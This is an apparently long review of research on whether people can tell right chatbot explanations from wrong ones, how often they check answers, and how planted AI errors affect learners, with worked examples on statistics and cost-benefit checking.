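The 70% is less damning than it sounds because it includes ties. If two models were equally good, we would expect raters to judge either one equal or better in all the tied pairs and half of the rest. That comes to 60% if a fifth of the pairs are ties, and 70% if two-fifths are. The result therefore suggests that the workers saw the models as roughly equal, not that they preferred the weaker one. They also tended to give higher ratings to imitators built on larger models, so they noticed some differences in quality.

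Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two unlabelled answers, produced a similar result with stronger models. *VibeCheck* (2024) notes that Llama-3-70b was about as popular there as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although those two models did better on standard tests. Llama's answers contained more humour, formatting and examples, which voters tended to like.

Votes in newer arenas do follow ability to some extent. In *RSI Arena* (2026), human ratings of ten models correlated at 0.73 with the models' progress on benchmarks. But the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, and bulleted lists and bold text also helped. Adjusting for style narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 365 points to 208, so style accounted for part of the preference, but far from all of it. If the arena uses the usual scale, borrowed from chess, the best model would beat the worst in 89%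 of votes before the adjustment and 77% after it.

*What Wins a Vote* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models in an arena backed by the French government. Bold text and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning. This doesn't prove that the voters were fooled, because bold text can make an explanation easier to follow, and a model that writes well may also reason well.

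Two other studies suggest that people notice some differences between models. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers found posts edited by Gemma3:4b, a very small model, less trustworthy than posts edited by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (estimated difference 0.18, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.30). *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that human evaluators perceived substantial differences in accuracy between leading models. Automated similarity measures compressed these differences by up to 28 times.

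An arena voter, however, sees two explanations side by side, which a student usually doesn't. Where the two disagree, the voter can tell that at least one is wrong. A free user sees only Luna's answer, so arena votes probably overstate how well this user could judge it.

Experiments on political persuasion come closer to the student's position, because each participant deals with only one model. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their slight advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which small models can now do too.

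*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that persuasiveness rose by 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model scale, and that differences in post-training could matter more. Political persuasion isn't the same as trusting an explanation of photosynthesis, but if explanations work similarly, a company that trains its small and large models to write the same way should expect people to believe both about equally.

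### Why people might trust a free model as much

The inference about free models holds only if Luna is wrong more often than Sol, Luna's answers look about as good as Sol's, and readers judge an answer more by how it looks than by whether it is right. OpenAI's own tests support the first condition.

The evidence on whether weaker answers look different from stronger ones is more limited. In *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) generated 1,320 simulated health conversations with GPT-4o, which stood in for the free tier, and two versions of GPT-5.2. The stronger GPT-5.2 models wrote longer and more readable answers, while GPT-4o's were warmer. Scherr calls the gaps in quality "invisible to users", but the study included no human readers. GPT-4o is also older as well as cheaper, so the differences may have more to do with age than price.

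Even if readers noticed differences in warmth or length, they could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Warmth is not evidence of accuracy, and length can be misleading. On one professional health test, GPT-6 Luna, the weaker model, gave answers about a fifth longer than GPT-6 Sol's, so a reader who takes length as a sign of care would trust Luna more. OpenAI has also made the tone of its quick and deep answers more alike, at least for subscribers.

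Two medical studies suggest that users can't count on weaker models to sound less confident. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* found that less accurate models tended to report more confidence. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* examined the most serious errors models made when explaining scans to patients. GPT-4o mini, a small model, reported high confidence in 93.8% of these errors, compared with 61.5% for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, and their confidence ratings aren't the same as a confident tone in ordinary prose, but the results give no reason to expect a weak model to warn users that its explanation may be wrong.

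*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found no statistically detectable difference in technology enthusiasts' satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. But the survey compared different companies' chatbots, not free and paid models. Respondents knew which chatbot they were rating, and satisfaction depends on speed and design as well as the quality of explanations.

### What a model knows and what readers infer

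The strongest support for the inference comes from experiments on how readers judge a single model's answers. A language model's probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right, but the reader sees only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches the reader. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study (UC Irvine, 2025).

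In one study, 301 Americans each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. They estimated the chance that each answer was right, without looking anything up. In the study's illustration, a model assigns its answer a 46% chance of being right, while a reader of its explanation puts the chance at 95%.

The study compared readers with models on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so a reader who is 90% confident in each of ten answers, of which six are right, is off by 30 points. Discrimination is whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. It is measured by how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect discrimination gives 100%. A reader who said 60% for every answer in a set that was 60% right would be perfectly calibrated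 but show no discrimination.

| Model and questions | Discrimination by the model's own confidence | Discrimination by readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing, and on the multiple-choice questions they tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The rows don't show whether people trust one model more than another, because each model answered a different set of questions. The researchers chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so between 37% and 50% of the answers were wrong, far more than a student would normally see.

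At 59%, a reader who accepts 80% of the right answers would also accept about 70% of the wrong ones. If the reader could tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the model, at 75%, they would accept only about 46% of the wrong ones while still accepting 80% of the right ones. These are rough estimates, which assume that readers' confidence in right answers and in wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width.

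In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference too small to mean much.

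Readers were considerably less confident in an answer when the model said "I am not sure." They were also better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the researchers selected cases in which the wording matched the model's own confidence. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give a student the right one, though it could prompt them to ask a teacher.

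### How explanations, contradictions and sources change reliance

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured whether people accepted a chatbot's answers and how confident they were in their own answers afterward. Their 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose text came from ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

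| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages participants' accuracy on right answers and their accuracy on wrong answers. Explanations led people to accept more answers of both kinds. With an explanation and no sources, participants rejected 21.8% of right answers (under-reliance) and accepted 82.8% of wrong ones (over-reliance). They therefore accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, which is a little worse than if they had ignored whether the answers were right.

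The choice of questions explains part of this. Kim and colleagues used facts that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers were often the more plausible ones. We shouldn't conclude that people accept 83% of wrong answers in general. Participants' ratings of the explanations are perhaps more informative. Without sources, they rated explanations for right answers 5.52 out of 7 on average, and those for wrong answers 5.51.

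Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so participants could have spotted the error from the explanation alone. One from Theta included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and only on certain questions, so something else about those questions could have caused part of the difference.

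Sources helped more, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who clicked may simply have been more careful. Some participants also said that the presence of links made an answer more credible, which could mislead them when a chatbot cites irrelevant pages.

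In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, a study by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), four physicians sorted GPT-3's replies to patients' questions into more and less accurate groups. Members of the public then rated these replies and doctors' replies without knowing who had written them.

| Written by | Judged valid | Trustworthiness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, more accurate | 95% | 4.26 |
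| GPT-3, less accurate | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 |

Readers rated the more accurate AI answers slightly higher but still considered 87% of the less accurate ones valid. All the replies were short and about equally readable, so length can't explain the ratings. The participants only imagined themselves as patients, and people with a real illness might read more carefully. Since both groups of AI answers came from GPT-3, the study shows how people respond to differences in accuracy, not to differences between models.

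### Earlier findings on chat and on larger models

The chat format may make errors harder to notice. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (2024), Anderl, Klein and colleagues showed people accurate and partly inaccurate information in different formats. Participants detected inaccuracies better in static text resembling an online encyclopedia than in the same information from a text or voice assistant. This held with and without brand names such as ChatGPT and Wikipedia, so Wikipedia's reputation can't fully explain the difference.

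In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Early models often avoided a question or gave an irrelevant reply, which was easy to recognise as a failure. Larger models with more post-training got more answers right, but their failures were more often plausible wrong answers. People checking the answers frequently missed these errors on difficult questions.

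The comparison between free and paid models also depends on how easily users can notice their errors. If Sol's errors are subtler than Luna's, subscribers may accept a larger share of them, even though they encounter fewer. When a small model makes a mistake in a derivation, its explanation might be visibly muddled.

The link Zhou and colleagues found between larger models and more guessing no longer holds as generally. Some recent large models, including Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra, decline far more often when they don't know the answer. Chatbots with search also show users links, which Kim and colleagues' results suggest can reduce over-reliance. But people haven't obviously become better at spotting plausible errors. Kim and colleagues used text from GPT-4o, a newer model than those Zhou's team tested, and their participants still accepted most of the wrong answers.

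### The novice's problem

People usually ask for an explanation because they don't understand something, but judging the explanation often requires the understanding they lack. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* describes this as a paradox in which someone must already know the right answer to be sure they aren't being misled. People who don't know a topic are more likely to overlook nonsense that someone familiar with it would easily notice.

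The participants who answered multiple-choice questions in Steyvers and colleagues' study mostly had no expertise in the subjects, and they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The model did worse than usual on those questions, so the participants' doubts were reasonable, but they didn't know enough to improve on its answers.

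The results from Shekar and colleagues suggest the same thing, because the public accepted most of the answers that physicians had rated less accurate. This isn't a clean test of expertise, since the physicians' own ratings defined which answers were less accurate. Knowing the source of an answer also affected the physicians' ratings. Those who knew it rated the AI answers lower, while those who didn't rated AI and doctors' answers about equally. A proper test of prior knowledge would compare how students judge the same flawed explanations before and after studying the topic.

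The problem is less severe when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A student who can't solve a quadratic equation can still substitute the chatbot's roots into it and see whether they work, and anyone who can divide can catch the mistake about Brazil. But a claim about why the Roman Republic fell has to be compared with other sources. Substituting the roots also won't reveal whether the chatbot reached them by a faulty method, and the students who most need an explanation are the least able to judge its reasoning.

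### Cues that work, and trust after a visible error

Readers have some ability to judge explanations. In *VibeCheck*, logical rigour influenced votes on science and mathematics questions more than any other trait, while humour and emotional language counted against an answer. The people who ask such questions in a chatbot arena may know more than most beginners, but they were rewarding a relevant trait.

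Correctness also affects trust when people can see it. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), participants' trust in a conventional planning program rose from 5.68 to 6.27 out of 7 during the experiment, and the researchers concluded that correct plans were a key reason for trust. Adding explanations to a language model's plans made no significant difference. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that explanations increase reliance, but their participants were answering questions they found hard, while people can often check for themselves whether a plan reaches its goal. Explanations probably have more influence when readers have few other ways to judge an answer.

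Visible errors can reduce trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, found that people who had encountered hallucinations adjusted their trust according to what was at stake and how much they knew about the subject, rather than distrusting chatbots altogether. Some also relied on an intuition that an answer was wrong. This is roughly how a sensible user would behave, but the study relied on people's own accounts, which can't include errors they didn't notice.

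Free users could in principle learn from experience that their model is weaker, but only if they noticed enough of its mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the free model, Luna, gets 7 of every 100 questions wrong, that the paid model, Sol, gets 4 wrong, and that users notice 30% of the errors. Over 100 questions, a free user would notice about two mistakes and a subscriber about one. By chance, a given subscriber would still notice at least as many mistakes as a given free user about 42% of the time.

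## Whether people check answers before accepting them

Someone who can't tell from the text whether an explanation is right can still check it by working through the problem or consulting another source. In experiments, people often do neither, and they accept most of the wrong answers that researchers plant. It is less clear whether accepting answers unchecked is a mistake in everyday life, because checking takes time and chatbots are usually right on routine questions.

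### Wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave tested whether people check a chatbot's answer against their own reasoning. Participants tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

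Participants with AI access could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, inside the survey. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. Participants could ignore or overrule the chatbot. Across three experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 puzzle attempts.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, accuracy followed the quality of the AI:

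| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the puzzles. Across the three experiments, when they consulted it and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but gave a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time.

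AI access also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with AI and 65% without, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle and were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong.

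### Surrendering or simply agreeing

Shaw and Nave count accepting a wrong AI answer as cognitive surrender, and overruling and correcting it as cognitive offloading. The distinction depends on whether the person is still reasoning, but they inferred this from the final answer. A participant who worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and then saw ChatGPT give the same answer would count as having surrendered. Such cases were probably common, because people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

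We estimate that the AI caused roughly a third of the errors participants accepted from it in the first experiment. In the other two-thirds, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway. A wrong AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. Participants consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles, and it presumably made no difference to the others, so accuracy must have fallen by about 14.3 ÷ 0.528 = 27 points where they did consult it. They accepted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers in these cases, so only about 27 of those 80 replaced a right answer.

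Participants with an AI that was wrong half the time even did better on average than those with no AI, getting about 51% of the puzzles right compared with 46%. They would have done better still by catching its mistakes, but deferring to it was less foolish than one might conclude from the 73.2% figure. Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational, since a person may do well to defer to a system that is usually more accurate.

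In another experiment, participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, and they overruled and corrected 6.2% of the wrong answers they got from the AI. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants without rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

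Because participants received the rewards and feedback together, we can't tell which mattered more. Even with both, they accepted nearly 58% of the wrong answers. Students are usually in a worse position, since nobody immediately corrects them when they read a partly false explanation of photosynthesis.

People who trusted AI more accepted more of its wrong answers, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test accepted fewer.

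### A chatbot and a search engine side by side

Shaw and Nave asked their online participants not to use outside help, which ruled out checking the answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) made checking easy. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and links to sources. The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, was right on three of the six. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot answered Asian elephants, but the right answer was bottlenose dolphins.

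A button beside the chatbot opened Google's results for the question, and participants could also use other websites or chatbots. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a page other than an AI tool for every question, 54 for some questions, and 63 for none.

Whether participants checked an answer depended far more on the person than on the question. They were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were somewhat more likely to visit ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but this suspicion was unreliable because it also led them to reject right answers.

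Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an existing attitude that shaped people's decision to check. However, they measured it after the six questions, so checking could also have affected trust. A participant who checked every answer and found three mistakes might well have reported less trust as a result.

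People may also think they are more selective than they are. When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions, but only 54 visited ordinary websites for some questions and not others. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because participants could also have checked with another AI tool.

Using a search engine did not solve the problem. The number of ordinary web pages people visited did not predict their accuracy, though those who tended to consult additional AI tools did better. This is probably partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web sources conflict, so a quick search could easily turn up a page that supported the chatbot's mistake. They suspect that many participants stopped looking once they found one source that agreed with the chatbot. For most school topics,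 a textbook would be a more reliable way to check an answer.

People probably check answers less often in practice than they did in this experiment. Most people abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew that researchers could see which pages they opened.

### Giving up "I don't know"

People who can't check an answer can still say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this option with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details they expected a language model to get wrong, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did.

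| How the AI answer appeared (no reward for accuracy) | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live, on request | 36% | 6% |
| Pre-recorded, on request | 44% | 3% |
| Pre-recorded, shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

One experiment also asked about confidence, which rose from 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it. Yet in the three experiments that measured accuracy, participants without a reward got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and only 9.2% with it.

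The fall in accuracy is more worrying than the drop in "I don't know" answers, which isn't alarming in itself. Someone who has no idea what colour the uniform was has a reason to repeat the answer of a tool that has usually been right. But if people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have given about as many right answers as before, so some must have abandoned an answer that they knew or could have worked out.

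Financial incentives didn't restore people's caution. In some conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants with AI got 17% right, got 81% wrong and declined 2%, losing an average of 6.4 cents per question. Those without AI got 33% right and declined 21%, losing an average of 1.3 cents. The incentives did have some effect on people with AI, who consulted it slightly less often and got 17% right, compared with 10% without payment.

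The version in which the answer appeared automatically resembles a search page with an AI summary at the top. People in that version almost stopped saying "I don't know", even though they had never asked for the AI's help. But Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right. They also found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly, so someone who copied a current chatbot would have done much better than these participants.

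### Clicks and cross-checks in ordinary use

Pew analysed the everyday browsing of 900 US adults and found that they clicked a source cited in Google's AI summaries on just 1% of visits to pages with a summary, according to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

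The difference in click rates doesn't show that AI summaries have halved the rate of checking. Without a summary, people often have to click a link to get any answer, so many of those clicks aren't checks. The comparison is also observational, and Google may show summaries more often for simple questions that need no further reading. The 1% figure is more informative, because clicking a cited source is the most direct way to check a summary. But some people who didn't click may have already known enough to judge the answer, or may have looked it up elsewhere later.

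People who use chatbots rarely open sources either. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were still highly satisfied, including with systems whose references were less accurate. In the earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants also never clicked a link. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews similar findings and suggests that whether people check sources depends on how a chatbot presents them.

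Professionals seem to check more, at least by their own account. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers who use AI (17%) admitted to citing AI-suggested papers without reading them. The real figure may be higher, since researchers would be reluctant to admit this. They have more reason to check than a student reading about the Roman Republic, because they risk embarrassment if a paper they cite turns out not to exist, and 31 of the 75 said they encountered invented citations often or very often.

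Mistakes about health can also be harmful. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people in May 2024 about the online sources they had used for health information in the past year. For each source, they asked whether people had cross-checked the information and whether they had followed it. The last column shows the smallest possible share of users who followed the information without cross-checking it, calculated as the number who followed it minus the number who cross-checked it, divided by the number of users.

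| Source | Users | Cross-checked | Followed | Followed without cross-checking, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% | 14% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% | 14% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% | 34% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% | 36% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% | 29% |
| Voice assistants | 24 | 12.5% | 41.7% | 29% |
| Health apps | 54 | 11.3% | 58.5% | 47% |

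Chatbot users cross-checked less than people who used search engines, social media, health websites or forums, but they also followed the advice less. These two results may be connected, because someone who doesn't intend to act on advice has little reason to verify it. People in the survey also acted on unchecked information from other sources. At least 34% of health website users followed what they read there without cross-checking it, compared with at least 29% of chatbot users. Health websites are presumably more accurate, though, so trusting them is less risky.

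Only 63 people in the survey had used chatbots for health information, and 12 of them had cross-checked it. By standard statistical methods, the true rate for similar people is plausibly between about 11% and 31%. That rate is clearly lower than the one for search engines, but not clearly different from those for forums or health websites. The survey also predates the wide use of search in chatbots, and a person who cross-checked once in a year may have counted the same as one who always did.

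### When a check is worth the trouble

There is a reasonable case for not checking most answers, since checking takes time, most answers to routine questions are right, and a mistake often does little harm. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Kaiser and colleagues (2025) in which chatbot users visited fewer websites than people using Google but did no worse at the search task, so visiting more sites might have been wasted effort for them.

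We can make the argument more precise by comparing costs. A check is worthwhile when

cost of the check < error rate × cost of an error × chance that the check catches it.

Suppose a check catches 80% of errors, and we measure all losses in minutes of the user's time. The numbers below are invented.

| Question | Cost of a check | Error rate | Cost of an error | Expected saving from a check | Worth checking? |
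|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle curiosity | 2 | 2% | 5 | 0.08 | No |
| Routine homework problem | 3 | 2% | 30 | 0.48 | No |
| Hard homework problem | 3 | 30% | 30 | 7.2 | Yes |
| Dose of a medicine | 3 | 1% | 10,000 | 80 | Yes |

For the homework problems, a three-minute check is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 3 ÷ (30 × 0.8) = 12.5%, so it makes sense to check the hard problem but not the routine one. The answer about the medicine is worth checking even though it is the least likely to be wrong, because an error could do so much harm.

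The same rule can lead to different decisions for free users and subscribers. Suppose Sol, the model for ChatGPT subscribers, gets 10% of a student's problems wrong, and Luna, the free model, makes 75% more errors, for an error rate of 17.5%. If checking is worthwhile above an error rate of 12.5%, only the free user should check. A free user who assumes everyone gets the same model may skip worthwhile checks.

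Some checks are so quick that they are nearly always worthwhile. Substituting the roots back into a quadratic equation might take ten seconds, and with the other numbers unchanged, this is worth doing whenever the error rate is above 0.7%. Other checks are less useful than the formula implies because they can mislead people as well as correct them. Yazan and colleagues cite experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which people who searched online to evaluate false news became more likely to believe it.

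The rule could also explain why some people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment checked everything or nothing, which might otherwise look thoughtless. If all six questions seem equally doubtful and equally important, the rule leads to the same decision for each. Someone who trusts chatbots or is in a hurry will never check, while a more sceptical or patient person always will.

To judge whether checking is worthwhile, people have to know roughly how often the chatbot is wrong. In that experiment, it was wrong half the time, so checking would have been worthwhile for anyone who cared about getting the right answer. But participants who never checked had no good way to learn the error rate. Having never caught a mistake, they could have gone on believing that checking was unnecessary.

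An occasional check has some value even when it doesn't seem worthwhile for that answer alone, because the user also learns something about how reliable the other answers are. But it takes quite a few checks to learn much. Someone who checks 20 randomly chosen answers and finds no mistakes can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. This is reassuring for casual questions but not for medicine, and it is little guide to the error rate on harder questions than the ones checked.

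The consequences of a mistake are easy to misjudge. The student may not discover it until an exam weeks later, and it may harm someone else if the student passes it on. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the concern that people might stop fact-checking if AI becomes accurate often enough. By the rule above, it is sensible to check less as errors become rarer, provided people still check when a mistake would be serious.

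### Do planted errors exaggerate the problem?

Shaw and Nave's figure of 73.2% is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and they made about half of the answers wrong. At that rate, someone who consulted a chatbot 100 times would accept about 37 wrong answers if half were wrong, but fewer than 4 if only 5 were wrong.

There are also good reasons to expect people to accept a smaller share of wrong answers outside the laboratory. Researchers often choose unusually tempting errors, as Shaw and Nave did, or questions that participants have little hope of answering alone, as Marcoccia and colleagues did. Participants have little at stake beyond a few cents. They may also assume that a tool built into a university's survey is there to help them.

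But there are also reasons to expect it to be higher. People in an experiment concentrate on the task and know that someone will look at their answers, whereas a student at home may be tired and have three more assignments to finish. Frequent errors also give participants more chances to notice the AI's mistakes and become wary. Someone whose chatbot is wrong once in 50 answers may never become suspicious.

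An experiment in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) comes closer to this last situation. Participants answered questions about videos with the help of an AI that substantially improved their accuracy. In the final round, the researchers replaced it, without telling them, with one that gave deceptive answers. When participants hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, their accuracy dropped to around 20%. People therefore still accept wrong answers from an AI that has mostly been right, and the high rates of acceptance in other experiments can't be due only to the unusual number of errors.

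Trusting a tool that has worked well so far is usually sensible, so this doesn't make the participants careless. They could have caught the deception by watching the video, but they were using the AI largely to avoid watching it. Students who ask a chatbot to explain a chapter they haven't read are in a similar position. Laboratory rates of over-reliance are probably a fair guide to such cases, where the stakes seem low and checking would mean doing the work the students wanted to avoid. They are a weaker guide to what people do when a mistake would obviously have serious consequences, because even small rewards made participants more careful.

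## What a wrong explanation does to a learner

People accept most of the wrong answers that researchers plant, but they may not learn them. A student may copy a false claim about photosynthesis into an assignment and forget it within days, or may remember it, use it to make sense of the next chapter and repeat it in an exam. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to give learners wrong explanations and test those learners later without the chatbot. Hardly anyone has done this, so most of the evidence is indirect.

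### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

The most direct evidence comes from *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), in which Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for an online introductory statistics lesson and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the material. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, used the chatbot as they liked while working through practice problems. They also had an online textbook and could search the web. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus for using it to do so.

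*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a summary from Li's university, Stevens Institute of Technology, reports that participants had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% of the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. The errors therefore at least halved the number of problems learners got right.

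Some of this drop may reflect copying rather than misunderstanding, because participants could consult the chatbot while they practised. The study was also quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though it would be hard to explain a gap of about 35 points that way. Li and colleagues conclude that undetected errors harmed learning and made participants less confident in their ability.

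Participants who knew less statistics beforehand had larger drops, as did women. People with less experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which works badly for beginners. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) describes a similar pattern among computer engineering students, who caught errors most often in coding and other technical topics. Li suggests keeping chatbots away from students who are new to a concept, but they are often the ones who most want an explanation.

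A large drop in accuracy on the affected problems may lower a student's overall score only slightly. If a chatbot misled a student on one topic in 20, and their accuracy on that topic fell by 35 points, their score on an exam covering all 20 would fall by 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75 points. The loss would be greater if later topics built on the misunderstood one.

### Noticeable and silent errors

The harm an error does also depends on whether the student can spot it. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined the feedback GPT-4 gave 70 students on a mock statistics exam in Munich. About 7% of the feedback contained errors, even though the model had the instructors' solutions. The paper distinguishes errors that students can easily identify, which mainly frustrate or distract them, from convincing errors that introduce a wrong concept without the student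 noticing.

In one noticeable error, students correctly wrote that households spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income, but the feedback marked this wrong and gave 30 cents as the answer. In another, the model added birds and fish to a question about owning cats and dogs.

The silent errors included eight pieces of feedback that confused ordinal and nominal variables. Ordinal variables have categories with a natural order, such as poor, fair and good, while the categories of nominal variables, such as how people travel to campus, have no order. One student received feedback that the median can be estimated for either kind as long as the data can be ordered. But nominal data have no order, so they have no median.

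A learner who treats ordinal data as nominal throws away useful information. Suppose two students rate a course "poor", two "fair" and three "good". The median rating is "fair". A learner who thinks these categories have no order can report only the most common rating, "good", which makes the course look better than it was.

The opposite mistake produces a meaningless result. Suppose two people cycle to campus, three take the bus and two drive. If a student numbers these categories to enter the answers into a spreadsheet, the "median" depends on which number each category gets.

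| Numbering | Answers in numerical order | "Median" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 = bicycle, 2 = bus, 3 = car | bicycle, bicycle, bus, bus, bus, car, car | Bus |
| 1 = bus, 2 = bicycle, 3 = car | bus, bus, bus, bicycle, bicycle, car, car | Bicycle |

The confusion could also affect the student's choice of method in a later course. Six other pieces of feedback gave the impression that Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, is only for numerical measurements. A student who believed this might use a chi-squared test to see whether course ratings rise with grades. But that test gives the same result whatever order the categories are in, so it can't show whether ratings rise or fall with grades. The software would still print a number, and the student would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

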